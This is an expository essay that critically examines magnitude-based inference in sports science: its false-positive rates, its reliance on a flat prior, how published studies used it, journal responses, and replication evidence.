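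The comparison is valid as a point about hypothesis tests. At 6%, MBI has not rejected the hypothesis that the effect is trivial, just as a test with p = 0.06 has not rejected zero. But the significance tester reports that the result was not significant, while the MBI user reports that the treatment likely works. The cases would be parallel only if the significance tester wrote "likely effective" beside p = 0.06, which most statisticians would count as a positive claim.

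The same 2018 article gives a further reason to count "likely" verdicts. Hopkins and Batterham reject Sainani's suggestion of a strict one-sided test for benefit as too conservative. They report that the clinicians and practitioners they have worked with regard a 75% chance of benefit, the threshold for "likely", as "a cognitive tipping point for decision-making", provided the risk of harm is not substantial. They also hold that no error occurs until someone makes a decision about the size of an effect. A coach who changes the team's training because of a "likely" verdict has made such a decision, and if the new method is worthless, the decision is wrong.

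In clinical MBI, Hopkins and Batterham count "possibly beneficial" as a type I error when the true effect is trivial, because such a treatment is a candidate for use. They don't count "possibly positive" as an error in the non-clinical version, where the verdict isn't supposed to lead to a decision about use. Lohse and colleagues answer that this distinction would hold only if researchers using the non-clinical version waited for "very likely" before drawing conclusions, and in their review none did. *Major flaws in the Lohse et al. review of MBI* (Hopkins, 2020) rejects that reading of the papers. It cites Janet Aisbett, who reread a sample of them and found that authors had presented "possible" and "likely" effects as definite far less often than the review claimed.

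A better defence treats the labels as forecasts. Forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are accurate if it rains on about 30% of the days they cover, even though most of those days stay dry. On this view, the test of MBI is whether about 80% of the effects it gives an 80% chance of benefit are beneficial, not how often it produces false positives. This defence works only if MBI's percentages are real probabilities, which depends on the flat prior.

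### Is "unclear" an error?

When the true effect is zero, an "unclear" verdict is not a false claim, and none of the false positive rates above include it. The dispute is over how to count "unclear" when a substantial effect exists. Sainani counts it as a type II error because the study has failed to find the effect. Hopkins and Batterham don't, because the researcher has made no decision.

Hopkins and Batterham are right that "unclear" is a better conclusion than "no effect", but not counting "unclear" verdicts as errors makes MBI's type II error rate look very low. For the smallest important effects and ten people per group, they report type II rates of up to about 90% for conventional significance testing, compared with 0.5 to 5% for MBI. The 90% assumes that researchers read every nonsignificant result as proof that the effect is trivial. Hopkins and Batterham also simulated a "conservative"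 significance test, in which a nonsignificant result means only that the matter is undecided. Its type II rate in these small trials was at most about 0.4%, lower than MBI's.

Hopkins and Batterham object that the conservative test decides too little, since it reaches a decision in only 5% of trials when there is no true effect. Non-clinical MBI with ten per group leaves about 55 to 65% of outcomes unclear when the true effect is trivial, so it reaches a "clear" and therefore publishable outcome in the other 35 to 45%. Lohse and colleagues found false "possible" verdicts at the lower end of that range, about 35%, in the same design when the true effect is zero. A trial this small could hardly reach a clear verdict by showing that the effect is trivial, because its 90% interval is typically about 0.94 standard deviations wide and the trivial range is only 0.4 wide. So when the treatment does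 nothing, the additional decisions that Hopkins and Batterham credit to MBI are largely the same verdicts that its critics count as false positives.

Hopkins and Batterham also found that the average of all clear outcomes stays close to the true effect, and argued that the error rates must therefore be acceptable. That finding matters for meta-analysis, since a literature containing only significant results exaggerates effects, but it doesn't show that the error rates are acceptable. If a treatment does nothing, false findings of benefit and of harm are equally common and average out to zero, even though each one is wrong.

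### When the true effect is trivial but not zero

Both sides accept that calling a trivial effect substantial is a type I error. Hopkins and Batterham extend this to significance tests by treating "significant" as a claim that the effect is big enough to matter. By that definition, a conventional test has a very high error rate when the true effect is just inside the trivial range. With 144 people per group and a true effect of 0.199 standard deviations, the test gives a significant result 80% of the time, and they count every such result as an error. If the true effect were 0.200, the same results would count as correct and the 80% would be the test's power.

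For the coach, true effects of 0.199 and 0.200 differ by 0.005 cm of jump height. Any method that usually detects an effect of 0.200 will also usually detect one of 0.199, so we learn little about a method's quality from a very high error rate at the boundary. Clinical MBI also has a high error rate there, 71% at 0.199 with 50 people per group. A significant result also supports only the claim that the effect is not zero, which is true of 0.199.

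Hopkins and Batterham have a stronger case when they compare methods by the "very likely" standard. Even for a true effect at the edge of the trivial range, non-clinical MBI wrongly gives that verdict only about 5% of the time. When Hopkins repeated the simulation in 2020 with a smallest important effect free of sampling error, he got 5.8% with ten people per group and 6.6% with five. A researcher who claimed an effect only at "very likely" would make fewer false claims than one who relied on significance. But a true effect exactly equal to the smallest important one would meet this standard only about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Hopkins gives this as a reason not to require such strong evidence before using a treatment.

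A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, halfway between zero and the smallest important effect, avoids the problem at the boundary. At that effect size, Lohse and colleagues found false positive rates of 38% for "possible" and 19% for "likely" in the base case with ten people per group, compared with 6% for a conventional test.

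## Whether the stated chances are real probabilities

MBI's labels can be defended as forecasts only if its percentages are real probabilities. The coach's 81% came only from data on ten athletes per group. Statisticians and MBI's developers have argued since 2008 about whether such a number can be the probability that the training works.

### The Bayesian defence

Batterham and Hopkins called MBI "essentially Bayesian" in 2005, explaining that "we make no prior assumption about the true value". They avoided a more specific prior because they saw quantifying prior belief as a major hurdle. Their 2018 "Vindication" gave a fuller argument. A Bayesian credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. With a minimally informative prior, it coincides with the ordinary confidence interval. They argued that MBI's percentages are therefore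 posterior probabilities, even though the spreadsheet calculates them with the standard formulas for p-values.

By 2020 Hopkins was calling the method "reference Bayesian". On this account, the prior only has to be spread out enough to be practically flat across all the effects that the data leave plausible.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be for each possible true effect. If the prior is the same everywhere, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Here that is a curve centred on the coach's 3 cm with a spread of about 2.2 cm, and about 81% of its area lies above 1 cm.

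Mengersen, Drovandi and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Small Effects in Exercise and Sports Science*, wrote out a full Bayesian version. Their basic model needs a prior for each group's mean and for the variance within the group. They used a flat prior for the mean and a prior inversely proportional to the variance, which made the posterior for the mean the same t distribution that a conventional analysis uses. They also reanalysed an MBI study of altitude training in elite triathletes, with about eight men per group, and reached conclusions consistent with the original ones. Hopkins cites this work in support of MBI. But two analyses that both rely only on the data should agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the prior was sensible.

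The statistician Roderick Little gave the defence qualified support. In *Calibrated Bayesian Inference*, Little (2018) wrote that MBI seems to compute a posterior under a "dispersed" uniform prior, and that this is often reasonable. He classed it as "calibrated Bayes", in which analysts seek priors that give 95% credible intervals containing the true value in close to 95% of repeated samples. He added that nobody can state the chance that an effect is large without a prior, and that researchers should declare theirs and let others criticise it. In *Response to Little and Lakens*, Batterham and Hopkins (2018) accepted the description and withdrew their earlier term "hybrid". They said they had always been open about the prior.

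### What a flat prior assumes

Barker and Schofield (2008) had already shown in *Inference about magnitudes of effects* that magnitude-based inference is "approximately" Bayesian, with a very specific but hidden prior on the parameters. They told sports scientists who wanted probabilities to use fully Bayesian methods.

Hopkins and Batterham answered two technical versions of this objection. The first is that a perfectly flat prior isn't a proper probability distribution, because the area under an endless level line can't equal one. They replied, correctly, that a very wide but finite prior gives practically the same answer. The second is that a prior that is flat in centimetres isn't flat in logarithms. They replied that the prior should be flat on whichever scale gives the most uniform effects and errors, and that other scales are irrelevant. For changes of a few per cent, like the coach's,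 the choice of scale hardly matters.

The more serious objection is that a flat prior treats enormous effects as being as plausible as small ones. Sainani, Lohse and colleagues give an example in their 2019 letter, *Magnitude-Based Inference is Not Bayesian and is Not a Valid Method*. In one study, stretching raised a muscle's torque, or turning force, from 91 to 95 newton metres. Under a flat prior, the researchers would have had to consider a final torque of zero or 1,000 newton metres as plausible as one of 95 before seeing the data. Sainani and colleagues point out that effects in sports science are mostly small, and that MBI's developers promote the method for that reason. A prior that gives almost all its weight to enormous effects assumes that nearly every treatment does something substantial, and so makes benefit look more likely than it is.

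Some Bayesian statisticians are just as critical of flat priors. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) list the bad inferences that flat or weak priors produce among the weaknesses of their field. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the example of an estimate one standard error above zero. Such an estimate is indistinguishable from noise, yet under a flat prior it implies an 84% probability that the effect is positive, or odds of about five to one. The coach's estimate is 1.34 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of 0.20, and the same reasoning gives odds of about nine to one that the training helps at all.

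Sainani and colleagues also argue that if every 95% confidence interval in medicine were a credible interval, at least 97.5% of all significant findings of benefit would be true. That is hard to reconcile with how often medical findings fail to replicate.

### The coach's result under other priors

How much the prior matters depends on the data. Suppose the coach believes that most changes to a jump-training routine make little difference, and expresses this as a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, or 1.5 cm. About half of new routines would then have a trivial effect, a quarter would be beneficial and a quarter harmful. One in 20 would change jump height by more than 3 cm in either direction. This prior is illustrative, and it might understate the effect of training in a comparison with athletes who did no jump training.

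Hopkins (2019), in *A Spreadsheet for Bayesian Posterior Compatibility Intervals and Magnitude-Based Decisions*, provides a tool for combining a prior with a result. It weights each by the inverse of its squared standard error. With a prior centred on zero, a prior standard deviation τ, an observed effect d and a standard error SE, a normal approximation gives:

- posterior mean = d × τ²/(τ² + SE²)
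- posterior standard deviation = √(1/(1/τ² + 1/SE²))

For the coach, τ² is 0.09 and SE² is 0.2, so the data get 0.09/0.29, or 31%, of the weight. The estimate shrinks from 3 cm to 0.93 cm, and its standard deviation falls from 2.2 cm to 1.25 cm. The chance of benefit (the area above 1 cm) is now about 48%, and the chance of harm (the area below −1 cm) is about 6%. Both exceed 5%, so a result that was "likely beneficial" is now "unclear".

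The coach still learned something from the study, since the chance of benefit was only 25% beforehand and the chance of harm has fallen from 25% to 6%. But the data support a much weaker claim than MBI's label.

The next table repeats the calculation for other priors centred on zero. It uses the normal curve, so the flat prior gives a 3.7% chance of harm instead of the 4.5% from the t distribution.

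| Standard deviation of the prior | Harm | Trivial | Benefit | MBI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 3.7% | 15% | 81% | likely beneficial |
| 2.43 (12 cm) | 3.8% | 16% | 81% | likely beneficial |
| 1.0 (5 cm) | 4.3% | 19% | 77% | likely beneficial |
| 0.5 (2.5 cm) | 5.5% | 29% | 66% | unclear |
| 0.3 (1.5 cm) | 6.1% | 46% | 48% | unclear |
| 0.1 (0.5 cm) | 1.0% | 95% | 4% | very likely trivial |

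A prior centred above zero can raise the chance of benefit. If the coach had expected a gain of 1 cm before the study, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the chance of benefit would be 69% and the verdict "possibly beneficial". To get back to 81%, the coach would have to have expected a gain of about 1.7 cm.

Sainani and colleagues conclude that MBI's chance of benefit is an upper limit, and that any other prior symmetric around zero gives a lower figure. This holds for every prior in the table, but not for all symmetric priors. A coach who was sure that the new routine would either add or subtract 3 cm, with equal probability, would put the chance of benefit at 97% after seeing these data. Few people hold beliefs like that, so the claim is sound as a practical warning. For the chance of harm, other symmetric priors can give a higher or lower figure than MBI does. As the prior narrows,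 the chance of harm first rises, because the estimate moves closer to zero, and then falls, because large effects of any kind become implausible.

### How wide is a realistic prior?

The second row of the table uses Hopkins's own test from the 2019 article. He argued that a realistic but weak prior makes no practical difference to results from the usual small samples, so researchers can safely read MBI's percentages as Bayesian. His example was a prior centred on zero with 90% limits at the threshold for "extremely large" effects, which is 4 standard deviations for a difference between means. This prior has a standard deviation of 2.43, and it does not change the coach's verdict.

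Hopkins anticipated the complaint that he had chosen an unrealistically weak prior to vindicate MBI. He answered that extremely large effects do occasionally occur, and that his limits of ±4 standard deviations allow only a 5% chance of one in each direction, so the prior should arguably be even wider. But a prior must also give plausible chances to ordinary effects, and Hopkins's prior does not do so for jump training. In the coach's case, 4 standard deviations is 20 cm of jump height. The prior therefore implies that one new routine in ten would raise or lower jump height by more than 20 cm, half would change it by more than 8 cm, and only about one in 15 would have a trivial effect.

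Hopkins does tell researchers to check whether the prior affects the result. In 2019 he advised them to use a weak prior if it moves either limit of the interval inward by more than 10%. In 2020 he added that if a weakly informative prior changes the decision, they should justify the prior and report the new decision. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 cuts the upper limit of the coach's interval by more than half, from nearly 7 cm to 3 cm. But Hopkins would regard that prior as too informative to need checking, so his check covers only very wide priors.

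Hopkins goes further in his most recent full defence, *Replacing Statistical Significance and Non-Significance with Better Approaches to Sampling Uncertainty* (2022). Every Bayesian accepts that an analysis is still Bayesian when the sample is large enough to overwhelm the prior. Hopkins argues that it is equally Bayesian to make the prior weak enough for a small sample to overwhelm it, and that the prior doesn't have to be realistic.

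This is a good answer to the claim that MBI isn't Bayesian, but it doesn't make the percentages right. People with quite different priors reach similar conclusions when the sample is large, whereas a weak prior leads only those who hold it to MBI's conclusion. The coach would need about 200 athletes per group for the data to carry 90% of the weight against the prior of 0.3.

### Testing the percentages as forecasts

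MBI's intervals are calibrated in Little's sense, because they are ordinary confidence intervals. A forecaster needs a different kind of calibration, in which about 81% of the results given an 81% chance of being beneficial are in fact beneficial. Whether MBI's stated chances meet that standard depends on what proportion of the methods researchers test are beneficial.

Suppose the true effects of new routines do follow the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, and coaches test many of them with ten athletes per group. MBI would classify about one in seven as "likely beneficial" or better. Their stated chances of benefit would average roughly 90%, but only about 60% of these routines would be beneficial. If the true effects were spread as widely as Hopkins's prior, the stated chances would be about right.

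So the labels can't be defended as forecasts unless the effects researchers study really are that large. Cautious wording doesn't fix this. In *The State of the Art* (2018), Gelman agreed with Sainani that the MBI paper he had been sent made no sense, although he also considered type I error rates irrelevant to science. Batterham replied in the comments that MBI's scale is a little stricter than that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%, compared with 75% in MBI. The comparison is accurate, but under the prior of 0.3 the coach's chance of benefit is 48%, too low to be called "likely" on either scale.

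### The case against informative priors

Hopkins and Batterham avoid narrower priors for practical reasons. *Advice on the Use of MBI* (2018) describes a colleague, FeiFei Li, who compared how continuous and intermittent exercise affect markers of heart damage in marathon runners. The higher intensity during the hard intervals might outweigh the light exercise between them, or the reverse might be true. Hopkins and Batterham thought it unrealistic to expect her to come up with separate priors for the average change, its variance and how intensity modifies the effect.

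Hopkins also worries that priors introduce bias, because beliefs are unlikely to be centred on the true value and a researcher could choose a prior that favours the desired result. A meta-analysis gives a more objective prior, but it may combine studies from settings unlike the researcher's own. Shrinkage towards zero makes real effects look smaller and makes them harder to discover. If a sample is tiny, he would rather publish the wide interval as a reminder of how inadequate the study was.

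These are real difficulties, and the table shows how much the answer can depend on the prior, which two reasonable people might choose differently. But a flat prior is also a choice, and for most training studies it is less believable than a rough guess that effects are small. The bias argument is also incomplete. The observed 3 cm is unbiased in the sense that repeated studies of the same routine would average out to the true effect, but if most true effects are small, a single noisy estimate as large as 3 cm is probably too high.

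A researcher who can't say anything about the likely size of an effect can instead publish the interval without turning it into a probability. If the probability matters for a decision, Sainani and colleagues recommend justifying the prior and repeating the analysis with other priors. The coach could then report that the chance of benefit is between about 50% and 80%, depending on how sceptical the reader is.

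### A "likely beneficial" stretch

The letter from Sainani and colleagues arose from a dispute over a published study by Pamboris and colleagues, in which 18 people did both slow and fast dynamic stretching. Muscle strain, a measure of how much the muscle deforms, improved by 39.8% more with slow stretching, with a 90% interval from −16.9% to 96.5%. Under MBI, this result counted as "likely beneficial". Pamboris and colleagues relied largely on this result and several "possible" ones to conclude that slow stretching had improved both neuromechanical and sensorimotor performance more than fast stretching had.

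Sainani and colleagues calculated the p-value from the interval. Its half-width of 56.7% implies a standard error of 32.4%, so the effect was 1.23 standard errors from zero and the two-sided p-value was 0.24. The p-values for the other comparisons between the two were higher.

The published figures were also inconsistent. The paper gave the same effect in standardized units as 0.50 ± 0.89, which implies a p-value of 0.32 and a 72% chance of benefit, not the reported 80%. At 72% the label would be "possibly", but under MBI's own rule the result should not have had any positive label, because the interval from −0.39 to 1.39 includes both harmful and beneficial values. With the prior of 0.3 used for the coach, the chance of benefit would be about 39% and the chance of harm about 10%.

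When another researcher criticised the stretching paper, Pamboris and colleagues replied that their inferences were Bayesian, with a "default prior", and that their conclusions were robust. The paper had not described the analysis as Bayesian, and Sainani and colleagues objected that the reply still didn't specify the prior or test how much it affected the conclusions. They also noted that the paper cited an earlier MBI study with similarly weak evidence and presented its result, without caveats, as what the study "found".

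## What published studies did with the method, and how the field responded

The stretching paper may have been unusually careless. To see how researchers normally used MBI, Lohse and colleagues searched two research databases in August 2018, added the results of an earlier search, and kept 232 papers that applied the method to new data from people. Randomly chosen pairs from a team of five read each paper, and another reviewer settled disagreements. The pairs agreed on about 77% of the papers for a typical question, so some of the counts depend on judgment, especially counts of the results an author treated as findings.

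Many of the papers appeared in widely cited journals. The *Journal of Strength and Conditioning Research* published 35 of them, the *International Journal of Sports Physiology and Performance* 24, and the *Journal of Sports Sciences* 17.

### Small samples and default settings

Studies that compared groups had a median of ten people per group, and studies of a single group had a median of 14 people. Only 15% of the papers reported calculating power before the study. Researchers who used MBI's own sample-size spreadsheet often reported needing very few people, in some cases five, six or seven in total. Others thought MBI made sample size unimportant. Stanley and colleagues, who studied athletes' adaptation to heat in a sauna, wrote, "With this statistical approach, our sample size is not limiting." A single comparison of two groups needs about 136 people per group, even by Hopkins's own formula.

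Most researchers also kept the spreadsheet's default settings. At least 78% used the default trivial range, and at least 79% used the default 5% limit on the risk of harm. It seems unlikely that so many researchers, studying outcomes as different as jump height and muscle proteins, had separately concluded that 0.2 standard deviations was the right value for the smallest important effect.

Only 16 papers (7%) used the stricter clinical version of MBI, even though nearly half of the studies were randomized or crossover trials, which researchers use to test treatments. Lohse and colleagues suspect that authors preferred the non-clinical version because it gives clear positive results more readily. They can't show why authors chose it, but the spreadsheet displays both results side by side, so an author could see both before choosing which to report.

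The reviewers also recorded how strong a label authors required before drawing a conclusion. Authors accepted "possible" in 38% of papers, required "likely" in 43%, and set the threshold at a 50% chance in 8%. The reviewers couldn't tell in the remaining 11%, and they found no paper in which authors required "very likely". Hopkins disputes their reading of the papers, but some authors stated their threshold explicitly. Barrett and colleagues, for example, called requiring a 75% chance a "conservative approach to inference".

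### Thirty tests per study

The false positive rates for MBI's labels apply to a single test. The typical paper in the review had seven outcome measures and 30 tests of its main hypotheses. Only 14% of papers named a primary outcome, the one result used to judge the study.

Suppose the coach measures ten outcomes and the new jump training affects none of them. In the before-and-after design with ten athletes per group, each test has a 16% chance of producing a false "likely" finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false findings in ten tests is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so Lohse and colleagues put the chance of at least one at 82%. The next table gives their figures for four standards of evidence, and the last column shows the rate for one test multiplied by 30.

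| What counts as a finding | One test | At least one in ten independent tests | Average number in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" or stronger | 35% | 99% | 10.5 |
| "Likely" or stronger | 16% | 82% | 4.8 |
| p below 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 1.5 |
| p below 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 0.3 |

Tests on the same athletes are rarely independent. An athlete who happens to improve in one kind of jump will probably improve in another, so false findings tend to occur together, and the true chance of at least one is lower than 82%. The averages in the last column don't require independence. A typical paper about a useless treatment would still contain about five false "likely" results on average, although some papers would have none and others a dozen.

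Significance tests have the same problem at a lower rate, and statisticians usually respond by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. MBI's developers advised against this in *Progressive Statistics*. The MBI spreadsheets also can't analyze several follow-up measurements together, so researchers tested each time point separately. Townsend and colleagues measured five muscle biomarkers at three times after resistance exercise. A conventional analysis of each biomarker across all the time points found no significant difference between the exercise and control groups. Of the 15 MBI verdicts, one was "likely" and one "very likely", and the researchers presented these two increases as their main findings. At the rates that Lohse and colleagues calculated for typical group sizes, 15 tests with no real effect would produce two or three such verdicts on average, though usually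 not one as strong as "very likely".

### Choosing the label over the p-value

Nearly half of the papers (47%) reported significance tests as well as MBI, so readers can see what researchers did when the two disagreed. Hoffman and colleagues tested the dietary supplement phosphatidic acid in men who lifted weights. They wrote that conventional analysis "was unable to demonstrate significant differences" but that MBI indicated a "likely benefit" for squat strength and a "very likely benefit" for lean body mass. This wording implies that the benefit was real and the significance test failed to detect it. Four years later, Andre and colleagues gave the same supplement to trained men for eight weeks and concluded in their paper's title that it made no difference to body composition or strength.

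Nagahara and colleagues compared athletes' fastest and slowest sprints step by step. They said they adopted MBI because a conventional analysis "could not detect any significant difference", with p-values from 0.136 to above 0.999. Trying a second method after the first finds nothing makes a false positive more likely, whichever method comes second.

Moore and colleagues compared three timing patterns for protein intake after exercise and found no significant difference in nitrogen balance, a measure of whether the body is gaining or losing protein (p = 0.23). They nevertheless concluded that the pattern of intake can affect protein metabolism, citing two "likely" increases and one "possible" one. One of the "likely" effects was 0.59 standardized units, with a 90% interval from −0.28 to 1.46. Under MBI's default settings, this result should have been "unclear" because the interval extends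 below −0.2. The "possible" effect, 0.42 ± 1.00, should also have been "unclear" because its interval extends down to −0.58.

Other papers included no p-value, so Lohse and colleagues calculated it from the interval. In one, the researchers wrote that their training "almost certainly" improved countermovement jumps, with a 100% chance of benefit. Their estimate was 0.46 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from −0.10 to 0.91, which gives a p-value of 0.13. Applied correctly, MBI would have given roughly an 80% chance of benefit and the label "likely", so the claim of near certainty was the researchers' mistake, not a result of the method.

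Later researchers can come to treat such claims as fact. MacDonald and colleagues assigned ten people to massage their muscles with a foam roller after hard exercise and ten to a control group. They ran 39 tests, on 13 outcomes at three times, and concluded that foam rolling improved jump height and range of motion. At 48 hours MBI gave a 92% chance of a worthwhile gain in jump height, although the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 5.82 cm. Lohse and colleagues rechecked six of the results with one-sided tests at the 0.05 level. None showed a worthwhile improvement, and four showed only that foam rolling had not made people substantially worse. Other papers had cited the study 258 times by January 2020, and all ten that Lohse and colleagues checked used it as evidence that foam rolling works.

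The reviewers selected these cases to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often authors overrode a nonsignificant p-value. The counts of sample sizes, settings and thresholds come from all 232 papers and are better evidence about ordinary practice.

### "You can get your stuff into press"

MBI's developers, Hopkins and Batterham, openly described its appeal to researchers, writing in 2018 that their tools gave researchers "an avenue for publishing previously unpublishable effects from small samples". Lohse and colleagues also quote proponents of the method explaining that nonsignificant effects in small studies are often "clear" under MBI, so "You can get your stuff into press."

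Hopkins and Batterham saw this as a benefit to science and to students. They pointed to the small bias in their simulated MBI outcomes and argued that a meta-analysis of many small studies covers more kinds of athletes and settings than one of a few large studies. They also said young researchers find it dispiriting to have papers rejected because they couldn't recruit enough competitive athletes. A Canadian physiologist who had recently finished a PhD wrote to thank them, comparing the discovery of MBI to taking the red pill in *The Matrix*.

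The point about rejected studies is a good one, because a trial with ten people per group can contribute to a meta-analysis, and discarding it because p was 0.20 wastes the athletes' time. But a meta-analyst needs only the estimate and its standard error. Lohse and colleagues suggest publishing such trials as pilot studies or describing the data without drawing inferences. They also recommend registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. All of these would have got students' work into print without calling effects "likely". MBI appealed to authors because it worked with journals as they were. Editors and reviewers wanted a positive finding, and MBI gave them one.

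### The press and the journals

The dispute reached a wider public in May 2018, when the news site FiveThirtyEight published "How Shoddy Statistics Found a Home in Sports Research". Christie Aschwanden, a journalist who co-wrote the article, had sent Sainani the MBI papers after a conference panel the previous autumn, and Sainani's critique grew out of that exchange. In *Moving Beyond Magnitude Based Inferences*, Lakens (2018) thought the article somewhat too critical but expected Sainani's paper to have more effect than earlier criticisms had. Quartz and *The Sydney Morning Herald* ran critical pieces in 2019, and the *Herald*'s headline used the phrase "statistical cult".

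*Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise* was the first journal to act. It had published *Progressive Statistics* in 2009, and later the critiques by Welsh and Knight and by Sainani. In 2018 its editor-in-chief, Bruce Gladden, told his associate editors to stop accepting papers that used MBI. Nevill, Williams and colleagues (2018) reported in *Can we trust "Magnitude-based inference"?* that this policy would last until a recognized statistics journal had published a properly vetted account of the method.

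That article, published on 4 November 2018, stated the policy of the *Journal of Sports Sciences*. The journal's editorial board agreed unanimously that authors should use MBI "with caution" until academic and medical statisticians endorsed it. Nevill and colleagues worried that athletes would spend time, money and energy on several methods that did not work. They also complained that both sides of the debate had ignored a more basic problem. Measurements such as strength and oxygen uptake can't fall below zero and tend to have a long upper tail, so the symmetric intervals that MBI and most conventional tests rely on can be misleading.

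*Sports Biomechanics* went further on 16 July 2020, when Harrison, McErlain-Naylor and colleagues announced in *Recommendations for statistical analysis involving null hypothesis significance testing within Sports Biomechanics* that the journal would reject MBI papers without review until the method had proved robust and gained general recognition. They thanked Sainani for her advice on the article, so the decision was not an independent check on her criticisms.

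Hopkins and Batterham answered Gladden's demand for a statistical publication by pointing to papers from 1994 onwards in *Statistics in Medicine* and several medical journals that had used the same calculation and interpreted it as Bayesian. Those papers support the percentages but not the rules for turning them into conclusions. Hopkins and Batterham cited their own simulations and "an informal survey of researchers on a mailing list" for the probability thresholds.

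They also advised authors who wanted to publish in Gladden's journal to call their analysis "reference Bayesian with a dispersed uniform prior". They reasoned that the journal could hardly refuse, because it had just accepted a letter recommending Bayesian methods. None of the 232 papers in the review had described its analysis as Bayesian. An author who followed this advice could run the same spreadsheet, get the same verdicts and change only the description, although naming the prior would at least let reviewers question it.

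### A new name, and use since 2020

Hopkins renamed the method magnitude-based decisions in 2019. Sander Greenland, one of the statisticians who wrote the guide to p-values, had urged him to present it as a set of hypothesis tests. Greenland had also suggested that researchers replace most claims of discovery with descriptions of the data. Hopkins adopted the first suggestion but defended making decisions, writing that sports scientists often do research to find out whether an intervention is worth using in their own setting.

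Researchers were slow to adopt the new name. On 7 May 2020, Lohse and colleagues searched Google Scholar for 2020 papers and got 55 results for the old name, "magnitude based inferences", and 17 for the new one, "magnitude based decisions". A search for the old name from the start of 2019 gave 350 results, or about 295 for 2019 alone. Fifty-five in a little over four months is a rate of about 160 a year, so use may already have been falling. The comparison is rough, because search engines take time to index new papers and some of the results would have been articles criticizing the method.

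Evidence from after May 2020 is less direct. In a report on the 2020 meeting of the European College of Sport Science, Hopkins wrote that "almost everyone has scuttled back" to significance testing after the attacks on MBI. But Beato (2022), in *Recommendations for the design of randomized controlled trials in strength and conditioning*, still thought it necessary to tell researchers not to use MBI under either name.

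### Hopkins's survey of conference talks

Hopkins then tried to show that the return to significance testing had done harm. In *Misleading Conclusions Based on Statistical Significance and Non-significance* (2021), he reviewed 33 presentations from the same 2020 conference. He counted how many presenters treated a significant effect as substantial and how many treated a nonsignificant one as trivial. He then set a smallest important effect for each result and checked whether the data justified the conclusion.

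At least 28 of 31 presenters (90%) treated significant effects as substantial, and at least 20 of 27 (74%) treated nonsignificant effects as trivial. Of the 31 significant effects with enough data to check, 16 were decisively substantial by Hopkins's standard, three were decisively trivial, and the other 12 could have been either. None of the 20 nonsignificant effects was decisively trivial, and half were compatible with both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

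The result for nonsignificant effects is convincing. A presenter who reports "no effect for the upper body (p=0.27)" has mistaken a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. The 90% figure is weaker. Hopkins counted a statement that mental fatigue "had an effect" on rugby players' tackling as a claim that the effect was substantial, even though a significant result supports the claim that there was some effect. When a presenter gave only "p<0.05", he entered 0.05 in his spreadsheet, which would make some effects look less certain than they were. He also classified everything himself and covered only the sessions on acute effects, injury and nutrition.

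He counted an effect as decisively substantial only if the data rejected the opposite hypothesis at the 0.05 level, which is MBI's "very likely". About half of the significant results met that standard, but none of the MBI papers in the review had required it. Hopkins would answer that "likely" conveys uncertainty and "significant" doesn't. That is true of the words, but authors who star every "likely" result in a table and base their conclusions on those results remove the uncertainty. Hopkins did admit a related weakness in one version of his method, which weighs the odds of benefit against the odds of harm. It approved every significant effect that standard clinical MBI had left unclear, which, he wrote, seemed to make it "almost as misleading as statistical significance".

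### Yes-or-no claims without p-values

Many statisticians have hoped that researchers would draw more careful conclusions if they stopped relying on p-values. Lohse and colleagues treated MBI as a natural experiment, because hundreds of researchers had adopted a method meant to give graded probabilities instead of a single cutoff. These researchers used "possible" and "likely" as cutoffs, much as others use p < 0.05. They used symbols to mark the results that passed, discussed those and ignored the rest. Lohse and colleagues concluded that MBI had not reduced yes-or-no claims, and that it generally led to more exaggeration than significance testing.

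The first conclusion has better support than the second. The reviewers did not read a comparable set of papers that used only p-values, so they couldn't measure which group's claims were more exaggerated. Nearly half of the MBI papers also contained significance tests, so MBI had not replaced p-values in them. Lohse and colleagues credit MBI with moving the field away from its fixation on p < 0.05 and think the method may be less open to deliberate manipulation of results around that cutoff.

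In 2015 the psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* barred p-values, confidence intervals and statements about significance, with a similar outcome. A later review of 31 of its papers found that authors often claimed more than their data supported, and Harrison and colleagues add that the papers no longer contained the information readers needed to notice this. Most MBI papers do contain that information, and Lohse and colleagues built an online tool that converts published MBI results into conventional p-values. They consider the means and intervals in those papers usable even where the conclusions are not. The argument has since moved to physiotherapy, where journal editors advised researchers to abandon significance tests. Lohse responded in *No Estimation without Inference* (2022).

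### How well sports-science findings replicate

If MBI led journals to publish many false findings, those findings should fail to replicate in other laboratories. The first large replication project in sports science reported its results in 2025, but it tested different papers.

*Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) reports on volunteer laboratories' replications of 25 studies published in leading journals between 2016 and 2021. The original studies had an average of 17 participants, and the replications had 33. A replication succeeded if the effect was again significant in the same direction and was not significantly smaller than the original. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) were significant again, but seven of those had effects significantly smaller than the original, which left seven successes (28%). The effect was smaller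 in 22 of the 25 replications, and the median reduction was 75%.

Murphy and colleagues caution that 25 studies can't represent a whole field. Some of the replications were also too small. When the replicators had no better basis for choosing a sample size, they doubled the original one, which gives only about a 50% chance of a significant result if the original p-value was 0.03. Low power may therefore explain some of the 11 non-significant replications, but it can't easily explain why the estimates fell so far.

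Selective publication probably explains much of that fall. For *On the replicability of sports and exercise science research*, Mesquida, Murphy and colleagues (2025) collected one p-value from each of 350 studies in ten journals and analyzed the 269 that met their criteria. They used the z-curve, a method that estimates the studies' average power from the pattern of their p-values. Average power was 11% (95% interval 5% to 33%), yet 68% of the results were significant. A gap that large suggests selective publication, reworked analyses, or both.

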